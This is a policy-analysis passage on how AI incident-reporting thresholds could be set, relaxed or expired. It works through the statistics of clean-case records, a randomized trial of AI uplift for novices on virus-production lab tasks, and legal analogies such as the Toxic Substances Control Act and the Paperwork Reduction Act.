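Suppose an authority has received *n* reports about a hazard and none describes any harm. If each case has the same probability *p* of causing harm, and the cases are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For large *n*, this gives

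upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean cases, the authority can put the rate below about 1 per cent. With 20 it can say only that the rate is below about 14 per cent, and to get down to one in 1,000 it needs 3,000. A single harmful case among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on how severe the harm is. If each harmful case cost $1 billion, the expected loss could be as high as $10 million per case. Three hundred clean cases might therefore justify raising the reporting threshold for minor harms but not for catastrophic ones.

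AI reports rarely meet the conditions for even this much confidence, because cases often share a cause. The roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test, for example, were not independent trials, because they came from a few models and could talk to one another. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation within a group. If the 300 cases came from ten models, with 30 cases each and a correlation of 0.3, they would provide only as much evidence as about 31 independent cases.

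Developers also fail to notice or report some harmful cases. OpenAI took more than a month to discover that someone had accessed the Australian Medicare portal, and until then its records would have shown no incident. If only half of harmful cases reach the authority, 300 cases justify no more confidence than 150 would with full reporting.

Finally, evidence about old models is less informative about new ones. Suppose the 300 cases are spread evenly over five generations of models, and a case from each generation counts half as much as one from the next. The 300 cases then count as much as about 116 cases from the current generation.

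| Invented problem with 300 clean cases | Equivalent number of good cases | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| Ten models, correlation of 0.3 within each | 31 | 9% |
| Half of harmful cases unreported | 150 | 2% |
| Five generations, each worth half the next | 116 | 2.5% |
| All three problems together | about 6 | about 40% |

The last row is only a rough combination, but it shows how little an apparently long record may prove.

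Counting clean cases helps only when people don't know how likely the harm is. If they don't know the path to harm, the hazard should change tier when somebody can explain and reproduce the behaviour, because the authority can then add a specific event to its list. If they can't measure the capability reliably, the tier should change only after independent testers get similar results by different methods. An authority needs much less evidence to tighten a tier than to relax one, since a single well-documented case can prove that a path to harm exists.

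### A laboratory trial that left the question open

The best experiment so far on AI and biological risk shows how hard it is to settle which tier a hazard belongs in. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

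Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

So few people finished that the comparison is weak. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Given the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

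After seeing the low completion rates, they then decided to combine the results from all five laboratory tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by a quarter or raised it to more than double, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

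Suppose an authority had announced before the trial that it would raise the reporting threshold if the upper end of the interval was below 1.5, and impose a stricter regime if the lower end was above 1. The result meets neither condition, so the hazard would stay in its current tier.

People who want to limit reporting to established risks can point to the trial's main result. Language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but novices did not complete more of the core sequence with the models' help. A reporting duty triggered by test scores would have produced reports about an ability that most novices could not use. The result is a good argument against treating a benchmark as proof of danger, but the trial was too small to show that the danger is negligible.

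Someone who favours low thresholds would emphasise the intermediate steps and the width of the interval, which runs from no benefit to a large one. Another result could therefore change what officials decide, which makes further reports valuable. However, if this trial would not persuade supporters to raise the threshold, they should say in advance what result would, so that they can't respond to each disappointing trial by asking for another.

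A larger trial would help, but with a baseline completion rate of 6.6 per cent, it would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Measuring progress through the intermediate steps, as they recommend, might be cheaper because almost every participant provides some information.

Either side would also be relying on old evidence, because the newest models in the trial came out in August 2025. By June 2026 Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5 could give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and we cannot check that judgment with a trial of 2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. They also left out some of the hardest practical work, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory,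 so the trial does not show that novices could carry out a whole project alone.

### Mild hazards and real ones

If later trials put the effect of AI between 0.9 and 1.1, the hazard would have proved mild, and the authority could raise the reporting threshold or drop the duty. An estimate between 3 and 5 would show that the hazard was real. Either result would make the hazard better understood, so a law that lowered thresholds only for poorly understood hazards would relax the duty in both cases.

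*Legal Considerations* describes a definition that would cover models with unfamiliar risks until regulators knew the models well enough. Its weakness is that a familiar model is not necessarily safe. The US Toxic Substances Control Act makes a similar distinction between new chemicals and those on an official list. A chemical can join the list because a company has started making it, and tens of thousands were included at the start because they were already on the market, so being listed does not mean that a chemical is safe.

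A law could provide two ways for a hazard to leave a provisional tier. If the hazard proved mild, it would move to a higher reporting threshold. If it proved real, it would become an established risk, with urgent deadlines and perhaps compulsory safeguards. By then, developers would know which events to look for, so they would no longer need to write open-ended descriptions of strange behaviour, and the authority could fairly fine them for missing an event.

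Officials also have to ask why a hazard looks mild. A lack of incidents among the organisations that used Mythos Preview for defence, for example, would be weak evidence of what criminals could do with the same model. If a hazard has caused no harm because safeguards are working, the authority can raise the reporting threshold only while developers keep those safeguards in place.

### Who has to prove what

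Critics of broad reporting want low provisional thresholds to expire unless renewed. Officials have little reason to abolish a duty that places no burden on them, and the $10,000 threshold for American cash reports has not changed since 1972. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and his co-authors expect California's early design choices to shape how it manages AI risks for years. An expiry date would also force somebody to read the reports. French officials might have struggled to justify renewing the nanomaterials register, since they had never used it to ask a company about toxicity or exposure.

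The Paperwork Reduction Act already imposes a rule like this on American federal agencies. They need approval before collecting information from the public, and each approval lasts no more than three years. To continue, an agency must explain again why it needs the information and how much work it takes people to provide it. Agencies routinely obtain renewals, so expiry seems to impose some discipline without ending many useful collections.

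Supporters of low thresholds want to keep them until evidence shows that the hazard is mild. If thresholds expired unless renewed, a reporting duty might lapse because a legislature was deadlocked or an agency was short of staff, even though nobody had learned anything about the danger. Developers would also gain from withholding information, since fewer worrying reports would make renewal harder to justify. But a threshold that stays until somebody proves a system safe may never rise, because nobody can completely rule out an unfamiliar ability.

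Before 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act let a company start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the government, unless the Environmental Protection Agency intervened. Congress changed this default in 2016 by requiring the agency to reach a decision on the risk first. Companies must now wait for that decision, which often takes longer than 90 days. Delay matters less for a reporting duty, because the developer can release its model before the regulator decides.

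The burden of proof can depend on the decision. A developer that wants an exemption for its own model should have to supply the evidence, as under the EU's presumption, because it has the model and the test records. The authority should have to justify keeping a whole tier, because only it can compare reports from different companies. If the authority has received too few complete reports to judge, the law could extend the tier once, for a fixed period, and require developers to supply the missing information.

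Legislators could also tie expiry to the number of cases instead of a date. But if 15 companies each reported one case a quarter, the authority would need five years to collect 300, and by then most of the cases would concern models no longer in use. For hazards that change this quickly, a renewal period of a year or two is more realistic. The authority would publish in advance what evidence would lead it to raise the threshold, keep it or impose a stricter regime.
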